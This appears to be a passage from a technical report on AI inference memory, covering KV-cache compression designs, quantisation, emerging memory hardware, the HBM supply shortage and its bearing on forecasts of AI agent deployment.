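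| Design | Cache per token | Cache for 128,000 tokens | Operations per byte read in decode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-head, 70B Llama-type model, 16 bits | 2.6 MB | 336 GB | 1 |
| Grouped-query, Llama 3 70B, 16 bits | 328 KB | 42 GB | 8 |
| Latent, Kimi K2, 8 bits | 35 KB | 4.5 GB | about 242 |

Latent attention needs extra arithmetic because every head works with the whole compressed list. For each stored token, a head performs 2 × (576 + 512) = 2,176 operations, compared with 512 for an ordinary head of 128 numbers. *GQLA* (2026) calculates that DeepSeek-V3, with 128 heads and a 16-bit cache, performs 242 operations per byte read. Kimi K2 has the same ratio because it has half as many heads and, with an 8-bit cache, reads half as many bytes.

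That is just below the H100's ridge point of 295 for 16-bit arithmetic, so latent attention uses the chip's arithmetic and bandwidth almost equally and leaves little spare arithmetic for speculative decoding. When DeepSeek-V3 processes two tokens per step, attention becomes compute-bound. *GQLA* estimates that attention then takes 4.61 microseconds instead of 2.82, so the gain is a factor of 1.22 rather than the ideal 2. *AMLA* (2025) likewise classes latent attention as compute-bound and the two older designs as memory-bound. At this point, storing fewer bytes no longer makes attention much faster unless the arithmetic falls too.

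### Reading or keeping fewer tokens

Sparse attention reduces how many stored tokens a model's main attention reads to produce each new one. A small component called an indexer scores every stored token for relevance, using little computation, and the main attention reads only the highest-scoring tokens. In SK Telecom's A.X K2, a model with 688 billion weights, it reads 2,048 positions for each new token regardless of the conversation's length. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (SK Telecom, 2026) states that long-context quality is unchanged. The model scores 94.6 on RULER, a test of using information from long texts, at lengths up to 256,000 tokens.

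Reading fewer tokens saves bandwidth but not capacity, because the server must still store the whole conversation in case the next token needs any part of it. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) reviews methods that save both by deleting tokens that seem unimportant. One of them, SnapKV, keeps about a quarter of the cache and nearly matches the full model on aggregate benchmarks. But deleted tokens can't be recovered, so if the answer could be anywhere in the text, quality drops abruptly once the server has deleted too much.

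DeepSeek V4 merges tokens instead of deleting them. Some of its layers combine each small group of tokens into one entry and use an indexer to choose which entries to read. Others combine much larger groups and read every entry. Both kinds of layer keep the most recent tokens unmerged, since these usually matter most for the next word. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026), with a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 10 percent as much cache and 27 percent as much arithmetic per token as its predecessor, V3.2. V4-Pro's cache is about 2 percent of what a common grouped-query design would need.

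DeepSeek went further in September 2026 with V4.1-Flash, which shares merged cache entries between layers and stores them at 4 bits. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) gives the cache size as 890 bytes per token, not counting the fixed number of recent tokens. This is about a quarter of the size of V4-Flash's cache and 1/437 of the first DeepSeek model's. Storing numbers at 4 bits instead of 16 explains a factor of about four of the latter reduction, so the remaining factor of roughly a hundred must come from changes in design. The cache for a million-token conversation now takes up less than a gigabyte.

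Serving software may not achieve all of these savings. In the AgentX results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the B300 server had about 750 gigabytes more room for caches than the B200 and held 21 million more tokens, or about 36 kilobytes per additional token. DeepSeek's own figures imply about 5 kilobytes per token. Part of the gap is probably due to the unmerged recent tokens, which servers have to save at many points so that conversations can be resumed from there.

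### Layers with a constant-size state

Hybrid designs replace most attention layers with layers whose memory does not grow during the conversation. Each head in such a layer keeps a fixed-size table of numbers, called its state. In the simplest version, the layer multiplies each new token's key by its value and adds the result to the table, instead of storing each token separately. It looks things up by multiplying the table by a query.

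The drawback is that stored items interfere with each other. SGLang's *Kimi K3*, an explanation of that model's design, gives the size of the error. If a head has stored values v₁ and v₂ under two keys at an angle θ, looking up the first returns

v₁ + cos θ × v₂

The error disappears only if the keys are at right angles. Kimi K3's keys have 128 numbers per head, so at most 128 of them can all be at right angles to each other, while a conversation may have a million tokens. Newer designs reduce the problem by correcting the table instead of only adding to it:

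new state = old state + β × key × (new value − value the old state returns for this key)

The model sets β between 0 and 1, and at 1 the new value fully replaces the old one. Qwen3.5 uses a version called Gated DeltaNet, in which a head's whole table gradually fades. Kimi K3 uses a version called Kimi Delta Attention, in which each row fades at its own rate.

Because some interference remains, designers keep full attention in about every fourth layer. Kimi K3 has 69 constant-size layers and 24 with latent attention. SGLang puts the model's growing cache at 27 kilobytes per token on each chip, compared with 105 if all 93 layers used latent attention. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) calculates that the cache is about 13 times smaller than that of Llama 3.1 70B. The constant-size layers add 54 megabytes per conversation on each of eight chips. Latent attention in those layers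 would need that much memory for about 700 tokens, so only shorter conversations use more memory with the constant-size layers.

*Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model with the same three-to-one mix, which handles a million tokens with about a quarter of the memory and computation of a full-attention design. Evidence on quality is thinner. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that, in experiments with models of 5 to 15 billion weights, replacing Gated DeltaNet with Kimi's version raised mathematics scores by about 2 to 6 percentage points and scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, by 5 points. These gains show that the way the state forgets matters, but both designs have a constant-size state, so comparing them can't show how much quality either loses relative to full attention.

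These layers also make it harder to reuse a conversation's history, as agents often need to do. A server can reuse the first half of an ordinary KV cache at any time. A constant-size state changes with every token, so the server has to save a copy at each point it may need to return to. On each chip, one copy takes as much memory as about 2,000 tokens of Kimi K3's growing cache. If an agent starts twenty sub-agents from the same context, they can share the growing cache for that context, but each needs its own copy of the state.

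### Fewer bits per number

Storing each number in fewer bits (quantisation) saves capacity and bandwidth in equal proportion. Storing weights in 4 bits now seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. SK Telecom found that A.X K2 with 4-bit weights stayed within one point of its accuracy at 8 bits. DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 use weights rounded to 4 bits for part of their training, so that they learn to compensate for the rounding.

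Results for the cache depend more on the method. According to Singh's review, KVQuant raises perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by less than 0.1 when it stores the cache at 3 bits. At 2 bits, its loss is modest and varies by task. Simpler methods get worse quickly below 4 bits because a few positions in the keys hold very large values, and rounding these causes most of the error. DeepSeek calls the loss from V4.1-Flash's 4-bit cache marginal, but it kept the recent, unmerged tokens at 8 bits because they were sensitive to rounding. Singh warns that such results are hard to compare because papers use different tests, context lengths and hardware.

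Further quantisation will also save less memory than earlier steps did. Going from 16-bit to 4-bit weights cut their size by a factor of four, but going from 4 bits to 2 would at most halve it and would reduce quality more. Developers who already use 4-bit weights will have to find most additional savings elsewhere.

### New kinds of memory

Hardware designers can address the same problem by increasing memory capacity or bandwidth. Groq and Cerebras keep all their main memory on the processor, so capacity becomes the constraint. Holding Kimi K3's 1,400 gigabytes of 4-bit weights would take about 32 Cerebras processors or 6,100 Groq chips, over three times as many as DeepSeek-R1 needs. Kimi K2's cache is compact, but a single 128,000-token conversation would still fill about 20 Groq chips.

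High-bandwidth flash stacks flash memory, the type in solid-state drives, much as HBM stacks ordinary memory chips. *HyPAIC* (Ha, Rhee and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each stack holds 576 gigabytes and delivers 1 terabyte per second, which is 16 times the capacity of a current HBM stack at about the same bandwidth. Flash takes longer to start delivering data, uses more power, reads in blocks of 4 kilobytes and wears out if the chip writes to it often. *HyPAIC* therefore puts only the weights in flash and keeps the KV cache in ordinary memory.

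The ratio of capacity to bandwidth is a bigger problem for large operators. Three such stacks could hold Kimi K3's weights. Generating one token for a single user requires reading 104 billion weights, or 52 gigabytes, which the stacks could do 58 times per second. But a large batch needs almost every expert at each step, and reading all 1,400 gigabytes takes nearly half a second, so each user would get about two tokens per second. Ha and colleagues accept that flash poorly suits the large batches in ordinary data centres, and propose it for personal computers instead. In their simulation, one machine with flash matched eight NVIDIA DGX Sparks, which are small desktop AI computers, on a trillion-weight model and delivered up to 3.59 times as much output per watt of rated power. All four authors work for SK hynix, which is developing this memory.

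A third approach moves some of the arithmetic to the memory. In *ThAME*, Dhingra, Pal and colleagues (2026) propose putting small processors underneath the memory layers, so that expert weights never have to travel to the main chip. They estimate speedups of up to 15.7 times over other proposed accelerators. Their design depends on an experimental type of flash and still needs a conventional processor for prefill. It also has to handle bursts of traffic, because nobody can predict which experts the next tokens will need.

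The Microsoft proposal described earlier, by Li and colleagues, is more modest. It connects several chips to terabytes of LPDDR6, a cheaper memory, using a new bridge chip that can add up results as they pass through it.

| Remedy | Capacity | Bandwidth | Main drawback | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM, for comparison | 36 GB per stack | about 1 TB/s | adding capacity means buying more processors | on sale |
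| Groq's on-chip memory | 0.23 GB per chip | about 80 TB/s | capacity | on sale |
| Cerebras's on-chip memory | 44 GB per processor | about 21,000 TB/s | capacity | on sale |
| High-bandwidth flash | 512–576 GB per stack | about 1 TB/s | slow for large batches, wears out with writing | simulated |
| Shared memory with some processing | terabytes per server | roughly that of HBM | requires a new bridge chip | simulated |

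The remedies now on sale ease the bandwidth limit but tighten the capacity limit. Remedies that would ease both have not yet been shown to work outside simulations, so for the next few years most of the relief has to come from model design.

### Savings against larger models and longer contexts

Model developers have used much of the memory they saved on caches to build larger models. Kimi K2 had a trillion weights in July 2025, and Kimi K3 had 2.8 trillion a year later. The extra weights take up 900 gigabytes at 4 bits each, while the cache shrank from 70 to 27 kilobytes per token at 16 bits. An operator would have to keep about 180 conversations of 128,000 tokens in memory before K3 needed less memory than K2. DeepSeek made a similar trade. V4.1-Flash has a quarter of V4-Flash's cache but nearly twice the weights, 552 billion instead of 284 billion, plus another 196 billion in lookup tables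 that the server can keep in ordinary memory.

Closed models seem to be growing too. Ha and colleagues cite estimates of up to 3.5 trillion weights for Claude Fable 5 and 5.3 trillion for GPT-5.5 Pro, though neither model's developer has published a figure.

Zhao and colleagues write that models' memory demands grow by more than 1,000 percent a year, while HBM capacity grows by less than 50 percent. The 1,000 percent figure looks far too high for recent models, since Kimi's weights grew by 180 percent in a year and its cache per token shrank. There is better evidence that chips' arithmetic rates are outgrowing their memory. Li and colleagues calculate that NVIDIA's arithmetic rate per gigabyte of memory rose about 34-fold from the V100 to the GB200. *Hardware-Efficient Attention for Fast Decoding* (2025) reports that arithmetic rates grow about 3-fold every two years and HBM bandwidth 1.6-fold.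 Even a model whose needs stayed constant would therefore be more likely to be memory-bound on newer chips.

Li and colleagues found that arithmetic per token had stayed flat or fallen since GPT-3, as developers turned to mixture-of-experts models. Kimi K3 is an exception. It uses 104 billion weights per token, up from 32 billion in Kimi K2, so the arithmetic done with the weights for each token grew slightly faster than the memory needed to store them.

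Context windows have grown almost as fast as the cache per token has shrunk. Li and colleagues give 160,000 tokens as the limit for DeepSeek's models in 2025, and V4 accepts a million. V4-Pro uses a tenth of V3.2's cache per token, but a conversation at its maximum length still takes about 60 percent as much memory as one at V3.2's maximum. V4.1-Flash's savings are large enough to break this pattern, unless contexts soon grow to several million tokens.

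Tokens per task have risen even more. The coding sessions that SemiAnalysis recorded averaged about 76 million tokens each, compared with about 9,000 for the single-turn requests in its older benchmark. Most of the 76 million are context that the agent rereads at every turn, so the need for stored memory grew by less than 8,000-fold. But no improvement in cache design comes close to a factor of 8,000, and a busy agent also keeps its cache in memory for much longer than a single request does.

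The savings shift the memory shortage from the cache to the weights. In Llama 3 70B, a cache of about 430,000 tokens takes as much space as the 16-bit weights. In V4.1-Flash with 4-bit weights, it takes about 310 million tokens to match the weights. A server running such a model runs short of memory mainly because of the weights, so shrinking the cache further would help little. Singh makes a similar point about speed: compressing the cache barely speeds up decoding when reading the weights takes most of the time. Only large operators have enough users to share each read of the weights widely, so the memory limit seems likely to last much longer for small operators.

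### Whether cheaper tokens raise total use

Efficiency gains can also increase demand. When a resource becomes cheaper to use, people may use so much more of it that total consumption rises, which economists call the rebound effect, or the Jevons paradox in its strongest form. Suppose the price of a token is proportional to the memory it needs, and that use varies with price to the power −ε, where ε is the price elasticity of demand. Then

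total memory needed ∝ (memory per token)^(1 − ε)

If memory per token falls to a quarter and ε is 0.5, people use twice as many tokens and total memory needs fall by half. If ε is 1.5, they use eight times as many tokens and total needs double. Everything depends on whether ε is above or below 1. (Memory is only part of the cost of a token, so the real effect of a saving on price would be smaller.)

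DeepSeek's developers expect demand to respond strongly. They write that V4's savings allow them to support million-token contexts "routinely", and that V4.1-Flash should open up new uses for agents by lowering costs. These predictions come from a company that wants people to use its models. The growth in model size and context windows is better evidence, because it shows developers using up memory savings as they make them, but it shows little about how users respond to prices.

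Customer use has grown. Quilici and colleagues report that agents now dominate traffic at companies serving models, and that in April 2026 spending on OpenAI's agents for businesses overtook spending on ChatGPT. They date the rapid growth to November 2025, when use of Claude Code surged. That timing suggests that more capable agents drove the growth at least as much as cheaper tokens did. Many users also pay high prices when cheaper models are available. Ha and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5 costs $50 per million output tokens, while Kimi (2026) charges $15 for K3. SemiAnalysis paid more than $3 million for the roughly 8,000 coding sessions it recorded, or several hundred dollars each.

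None of this measures ε. A cleaner test would track one model's use before and after a price cut, with no new version or rival arriving at the same time, but such periods are rare in this market. For now, the main evidence for a rebound large enough to cancel the savings is how fast total use has grown, and better models could have caused much of that growth even without price cuts.

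## Whether memory, packaging, logic or power is the scarce input

Better model design lowers the memory that each token needs, but the world's supply of tokens also depends on how many AI chips companies can build and switch on. Every chip needs processor dies cut from logic wafers, stacks of HBM, packaging that joins the two, and electricity. Extra supplies of one can't make up for a lack of another, so

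chips in service = the least of (logic ÷ logic per chip), (packaging ÷ packaging per chip), (HBM ÷ HBM per chip) and (power ÷ power per chip)

An input is binding if a larger supply of it would put more chips into service. Other inputs can be expensive or nearly sold out without limiting deployment. Designers can change how much of each input a chip needs to some extent, most easily by fitting less memory.

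### The case for packaging, logic and power

Packaging ran short first. TSMC joins the processor dies to their HBM stacks in a process called CoWoS. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest American designers of AI chips (NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon) used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output in late 2024 and early 2025. More HBM would have helped them little at that point, because little CoWoS capacity was left to package it.

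TSMC then expanded its packaging capacity quickly. It doesn't publish the numbers, but the analyst figures that Epoch AI uses rise from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025, almost a fivefold increase. The four designers' share of the output fell to 80–85 percent.

The case for logic rests more on future demand than on current use. In 2025 the four designers used only about 12 percent of the world's leading-edge logic wafers, while most of the rest went into phones, PCs and networking equipment. Epoch AI calls logic a "softer constraint" because AI companies could get more wafers by outbidding these other customers. But if AI companies' wafer use grew 2.5-fold a year, as the arithmetic capacity of newly sold chips has since 2024, their share would rise from 12 percent of today's supply to 30 percent after one year and 75 percent after two. The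 actual increase should be slower, because each new generation of chips gets more arithmetic out of a wafer. However, NVIDIA's Rubin and other new chips all need TSMC's 3-nanometre lines, which are only part of that supply and could fill up sooner. This is why Chiam and colleagues put logic ahead of memory.

Power matters because a finished chip can't run without electricity. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the worldwide power draw of AI computing at tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state. Artificial Analysis chose agents per megawatt as the main measure in its benchmark because it thinks available power increasingly limits AI capacity. According to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, the International Energy Agency's World Energy Outlook of November 2026 lists delays in grid connections among the limits on data-centre growth, along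 with shortages of packaging, memory and power equipment. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can support.

Power certainly limits some of these projects. It is less clear whether it limits total AI deployment worldwide, because a company can send its chips to another site where power is available. A company with a fixed power supply can also replace old chips with new ones. In the Artificial Analysis results, NVIDIA's GB300 rack served about 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200, so the gain can be large. But every replacement chip needs new HBM, which means a power shortage can increase demand for memory.

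Epoch AI's chip sales figures can't show which input is scarce, because they count all shipped chips, including any still waiting for power. *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026) reports on the 28 October 2026 earnings call of SK hynix, a memory manufacturer. The company's finance chief expects the power capacity secured by cloud companies to more than double in 2027, but expects supply to limit growth in the market for DRAM, the ordinary memory used to build HBM, to about 25 percent. SK hynix has an obvious interest in presenting memory as scarce, and secured power may arrive late. HBM output can also grow faster than total DRAM output. Still, a gap this large suggests that memory will be harder to expand than power in 2027.

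### How HBM takes capacity from ordinary memory

The most quoted evidence for a memory limit is weaker than it seems. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers consumed over 90 percent of the world's HBM by value in 2025, but manufacturers make HBM almost exclusively for AI, so these companies would probably buy most of it even during a glut. Their share also jumped in early 2025 partly because American export controls had shut out Chinese buyers. Epoch AI's estimate for packaging in the same year is also over 90 percent, so the HBM figure doesn't single out memory as the scarce input.

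The figure does show that AI companies can't get much more HBM by outbidding its other users. They need manufacturers to convert production lines from ordinary DRAM to HBM. There is much less room to expand this way than in logic. *The United States' Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites estimates that data centres will take 50 to 70 percent of all memory chips made this year.

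Switching production lines to HBM also reduces how much memory each wafer yields. Raghu Sreeramaneni of Micron, the third large HBM manufacturer alongside SK hynix and Samsung, said at a conference in August 2026 that HBM needs about three times the wafer area of DDR5, the standard memory in PCs and servers, for the same capacity. An HBM4 die has 256 separately addressable banks of memory, compared with 32 on a DDR5 die, and running them in parallel takes extra wiring and power delivery, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron warns HBM wafer penalty is widening with every generation* (2026). Each die also needs room for vertical connections to the dies above and below it. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) reports that in an earlier generation, SK hynix's DDR4 stored 85 percent more per square millimetre than its HBM3.

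Stacking also wastes some silicon. If each bonding step succeeds 99 percent of the time, about 92 percent of eight-layer stacks and 89 percent of twelve-layer stacks work. Patel, Xie and Bennett think defects in the dies themselves are a bigger problem than stacking.

Each extra gigabyte of HBM therefore displaces about three gigabytes of ordinary memory. Manufacturers accept this because HBM sells for about five times as much per bit, which brings in roughly 1.7 times the revenue per wafer. If the price ratio fell below three, the same wafers would earn more as DDR5. The shortage of ordinary memory has been pushing the ratio down. Contract prices for ordinary DRAM rose by 90–95 percent in the first quarter of 2026, 58–63 percent in the second and 13–18 percent in the third, reaching roughly 3.4 to 3.8 times their level at the end of 2025. Tom's Hardware attributes the third-quarter slowdown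 to electronics companies reaching the limit of what they could pass on to customers, rather than to better supply.

*Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026), also from CSIS, likewise traces shortages across several industries to demand for HBM. Makers of phones, cars and medical devices have faced higher prices, and the companies outbidding them have mostly been AI companies.

### What cost shares and prices can prove

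Memory has become the largest part of the cost of an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates its share of component costs at 52 percent in early 2024 and 63 percent in late 2025:

| Component | Early 2024 | Late 2025 | Range for late 2025 if all cost estimates are off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 52% | 63% | 54–73% |
| Logic | 14% | 13% | 9–19% |
| Packaging | 19% | 15% | 9–22% |
| Other parts | 15% | 10% | 7–12% |

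Total spending on these components rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the $30 billion increase.

Memory's rising share of chip costs isn't by itself evidence of a shortage, because designers have been fitting more memory to each chip. The change from 52 to 63 percent means spending on memory rose by 57 percent relative to spending on everything else. NVIDIA's H100 has 80 gigabytes for one processor die, and the later B300 has 288 gigabytes for two, or 80 percent more per die. The extra memory could explain the whole increase in cost share even if the price per gigabyte didn't change. Memory could also be expensive without being scarce. If memory makers could supply any quantity at today's prices, memory would still be most of the cost of a chip, but supplying more of it would not lead to more chips.

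High prices are better evidence, though they could have other causes. SK hynix made an operating profit of $62.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or 80 percent of its revenue (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*). At that margin, buyers are paying far more than the memory costs to make. A shortage would explain this, but so would slow expansion by the three companies that, according to CSIS, control 95 percent of world supply.

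CSIS adds that for NVIDIA and the large cloud companies "higher prices are not a binding constraint". Micron estimated the whole HBM market at $35 billion in 2025, while CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem* puts the planned 2026 spending of Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet on AI data centres at roughly $650 billion. Doubling the 2025 HBM bill would add only about 5 percent to that, so a high price does little to reduce AI companies' orders. A rich company can always get more memory by paying more, but while output is fixed, other buyers then get less, so the price mainly affects who gets the chips.

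Order books are more direct evidence of scarcity, but they also need careful reading. SK hynix says customers are asking for more than twice as much HBM as it can supply. Some of this demand may be inflated or duplicated, since a company that fears a shortage has reason to ask for more than it needs and to ask every supplier. *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, mentions reports of hoarding by both street traders and large manufacturers. SK hynix also says its DRAM and HBM are effectively sold out through 2029, but that includes sales still under negotiation. Its signed long-term agreements with 14 major customers, which are firmer because they require deposits, cover a little over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028.

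The most convincing evidence that memory is the scarce input is that some of SK hynix's customers are moving from stacks of 12 memory layers to stacks of 8. SK hynix said on its October call that these customers want to build more AI processors from a limited supply of HBM. The same amount of memory makes 50 percent more stacks this way. A company short of logic, packaging or power couldn't build more processors anyway, so it would want as much memory as possible on each one.

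The move also suggests that these buyers would rather give up capacity than bandwidth, because a stack's bandwidth depends mainly on its connection to the processor rather than the number of layers. Press reports that 董 mentions name NVIDIA as one of the customers and say it has also lowered its bandwidth target for HBM4. According to Epoch AI, large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK hynix production lines and the lithography machines for them, which suggests that they can't get the memory they want just by paying a higher price.

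This evidence makes memory the most likely limit on AI chip production since 2025, but the other inputs are nearly as scarce. When the four designers were using 80–85 percent of TSMC's packaging capacity, they could have increased output by at most about a quarter before running out, even with unlimited HBM. The scarcest input has already changed once in two years, and small changes in supply could change it again.

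### Two trends that seem to conflict

Sreeramaneni also said that the arithmetic performance of AI chips grows about threefold every two years, while HBM bandwidth grows less than twofold. That is about 1.7 times a year for arithmetic and at most 1.4 for bandwidth. The paper on hardware-efficient attention gives similar rates. Unlike Micron, Epoch AI finds that bandwidth is growing faster than arithmetic. It puts the combined memory bandwidth of all AI chips sold since 2022 at about 70 million terabytes per second, growing 4.1-fold a year, while their total computing capacity grows 3.3-fold.

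Part of the difference arises because Micron's figures are for the peak rates of a single chip, while Epoch AI's are for all chips together and so include growth in the number of chips. If bandwidth per chip grows 1.4-fold a year and total bandwidth 4.1-fold, the number of chips must be growing almost threefold a year. But this growth can't explain why the order is reversed, because tripling the number of chips triples both total bandwidth and total arithmetic, leaving their ratio unchanged.

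Whether arithmetic appears to outpace memory bandwidth can depend on the number format used to compare chips. A chip can usually do twice as many operations per second on 4-bit numbers as on 8-bit ones. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts 8-bit operations for every chip, which leaves out this gain. On that basis, the H100 and the B200 have almost the same ridge point (the ratio of peak arithmetic to memory bandwidth), just under 600 operations per byte, so bandwidth kept up with arithmetic between the two generations. But the B200's ridge point at 4 bits is roughly twice the H100's at 8 bits. A trend that uses each chip's fastest number format will therefore show arithmetic growing faster than bandwidth.

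But the 4-bit comparison exaggerates the problem for the weights. Weights stored in 4 bits also take half as many bytes to read, which cancels the doubling in arithmetic. By Erdil's formula for the best batch size, the H100 needs 295 users with 8-bit weights, and a chip in the GB200 rack needs about 310 with 4-bit weights. The GB300, which has 50 percent more 4-bit arithmetic and the same bandwidth, needs about 470. So the imbalance that Micron describes barely grew between the first two generations and then grew a lot in the third. (The KV cache doesn't get this relief unless operators also store it in fewer bits.)

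The switch from the H100 to the H200, which has 43 percent more bandwidth and the same arithmetic rate, moved the total the other way. NVIDIA reports sales of the two chips together, so Epoch AI estimated the mix by fitting an S-shaped curve to six pieces of public evidence, including news reports and statements by NVIDIA's chief executive. It estimates that the H200's share of combined shipments rose from about 5 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to 85 percent in the first quarter of 2025, which alone raised the average bandwidth of these chips by about a third.

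This is a large effect, but it happened only once, and NVIDIA's next generation went back to the H100's ratio. The H100 had itself cut bandwidth per operation by almost half from the A100, which had a ridge point of about 310 at 8 bits, and nothing since has restored it. The chips therefore don't support growth of 4.1-fold a year in total bandwidth against 3.3-fold in arithmetic, which would have nearly doubled bandwidth per operation in three years.

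The most likely explanation is that the two growth rates aren't comparable. Epoch AI published them separately, and its sales data start in 2022 for NVIDIA, 2023 for Google and 2024 for other companies. A running total that starts from almost nothing also grows very fast at first, so the choice of quarters matters a lot. Epoch AI's range of 4.0 to 4.5 for bandwidth growth reflects uncertainty about which versions of each chip were sold, but not the choice of quarters. The two rates are therefore weak evidence that memory has been catching up. The safest conclusion is that, at constant precision, bandwidth and arithmetic have grown at about the same rate since the H100.

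Both totals will probably grow more slowly from now on. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in the running total will gradually fall towards 2.5-fold a year too. These figures may include a temporary dip, since NVIDIA had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of July 2026. Hardware and the work it can do also grow at different rates. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimates that capacity for serving agents grew much faster than the 2.6-fold rise in 8-bit arithmetic.

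### How fast new plants can add memory

A new memory plant costs $15 billion to $20 billion, according to CSIS, and takes several years to come into operation. CIGI says building and equipping one takes at least two years. Dan Kim of the research firm TechInsights says it takes over three, and he expects the shortage to last far longer than the few quarters that some people in the United States assume (박, 2026, *AI가 바꾼 공식…"메모리 공급난, 몇 분기로 안 끝난다*).

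Some capacity is already on its way. SK hynix expects its M15X plant in Cheongju to reach full output by the end of 2026 and its first plant in Yongin to start production in 2027. Micron's two plants in Idaho will open in 2027 at the earliest. The largest projects are further off. Samsung and SK hynix plan to spend 800 trillion won on four plants in south-western Korea, where the government promises to have the industrial site ready within five years.

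Manufacturers can make more HBM sooner by converting existing lines, which requires tools for the vertical connections and for stacking. But HBM needs three times as much silicon per bit as ordinary DRAM, which limits how far this goes. If a manufacturer uses a quarter of its wafers for HBM, doubling HBM output would use up an entire 25 percent expansion in wafer capacity, leaving nothing extra for phones, PCs or servers. SK hynix similarly says that more plants don't automatically mean more supply, because HBM takes more resources to make and finer manufacturing processes no longer raise output per wafer as much as they used to.

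Estimates of when the shortage will end vary widely. Intel's chief executive expects no relief before 2028, and SK hynix expects it to last through 2030. Wang (2026) reports in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* that investors have begun to worry about a glut. Castellano (2026), in *Samsung's $34 Billion HBM Bet Raises Memory Glut Risks*, thinks the danger will come when the new factories start production. Bryant (2026) argues in *Micron’s massive profits are a guarantee of trouble* that profits this high will themselves cause problems.

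Past swings in the memory market support their view. In early 2023 the industry held 31 weeks of unsold memory, according to TechInsights' *DRAM Super-Cycle?*, and three years later it had a severe shortage. The long construction time helps cause these swings, because companies order plants when prices are high and the plants all start producing two or three years later, whatever demand is like by then.

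To protect itself from a glut, SK hynix has signed long-term agreements that lock in sales for about half its capacity within agreed price ranges. 권 and 박 (2026) report in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"* that it also plans to build the shells of its new plants early but open the clean rooms in stages and install equipment only as demand requires. These measures should make a glut less severe, at least if Samsung and Micron are equally careful. But the agreements leave about half its capacity uncovered, and customers might try to renegotiate them if prices collapsed. A shortage through 2027 looks likely because almost no plant started now could open before then. Forecasts for 2029 or 2030 are mostly forecasts of AI demand, for which a manufacturer with an 80 percent margin isn't the best source.

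### HBM production in China

China's shortage is different because its chip designers are largely cut off from the three main suppliers. Chinese companies stocked up before the December 2024 controls took effect. Samsung alone shipped them an estimated 7 million HBM stacks that month, worth about $1.4 billion. Kim expects the United States to account for 97 percent of the world's HBM demand in 2026, a share that reflects these restrictions as well as American spending.

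China's main DRAM producer is CXMT, which CSIS ranks as the world's fourth-largest. Patel, Xie and Bennett reported in August 2025 that it was expanding quickly, had stockpiled tools in case export controls tightened, and was on course to match Micron's capacity for making HBM's vertical connections by the end of that year. But it was bringing HBM2 into mass production, which is four generations behind the HBM4 that SK hynix now ships, so a similar number of wafers would provide much less bandwidth. Huawei was developing its own supply with the wafer maker XMC and the packaging company SJSemi, but only at research scale.

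More recent evidence suggests that most of China's new capacity isn't going to HBM. Choi Jeong-dong, also of TechInsights, expects CXMT to expand mainly in ordinary memory for now. CXMT already has about 30 percent of the Chinese DRAM market but almost none of the North American one. Apple has argued for permission to buy Chinese memory for consumer devices, which could ease the shortage in that market. This might also help AI companies indirectly, since cheaper Chinese DRAM would give Samsung and SK hynix more reason to move production lines to HBM.

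For Chinese AI companies, ordinary memory is a poor substitute for HBM. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that about 10 percent of the AI computing capacity shipped since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there, compared with 72 percent in the United States. Memory is one of several causes of that gap, and Chinese designers also lack access to TSMC's most advanced logic. Even if CXMT succeeds with newer generations of HBM, the supply of processors could still limit China's output of AI chips.

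## What a memory limit changes in forecasts of AI diffusion

Forecasts of how quickly AI will spread often start from the number of chips in the world and convert it into a number of users or AI workers. The usual conversion is a single division:

copies running at once = total FLOP/s × utilisation ÷ (2 × weights used per token × tokens per second for each copy)

This approximation is good for training and for prefill of short prompts, but it is less suitable for agents because it leaves out memory and the arithmetic for attention, which grows with the length of the conversation. It therefore gives the same answer whether each copy has one sentence or a whole book in its context.

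### How forecasters count AI workers

The compute supplement to *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025, counts the world's chips in H100 equivalents and expects about 100 million of them by the end of 2027. It projects that the leading company could by then run about a million copies of a superhuman model at some 50 times human thinking speed. It assumes specialised inference chips for this, so it partly accounts for memory bandwidth, but capacity would still be a problem. If each copy had 100,000 tokens of context and a cache as compact as Kimi K2's, the caches alone would take up 3.5 petabytes. They would fill about 80,000 chips like Cerebras's, which keep everything on the processor.

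Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, start from memory instead because they regard HBM as the bottleneck in chip production. They estimate how many chips equivalent to NVIDIA's GB300 could be built with the HBM projected to ship from 2025 through 2027, then multiply by the number of agents one such chip can run. For today's most capable models, the result is tens to hundreds of millions of agents. Working day and night, these agents would put in as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. At 40 hours a week per employee, that means roughly 33 million to 167 million agents. The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro.

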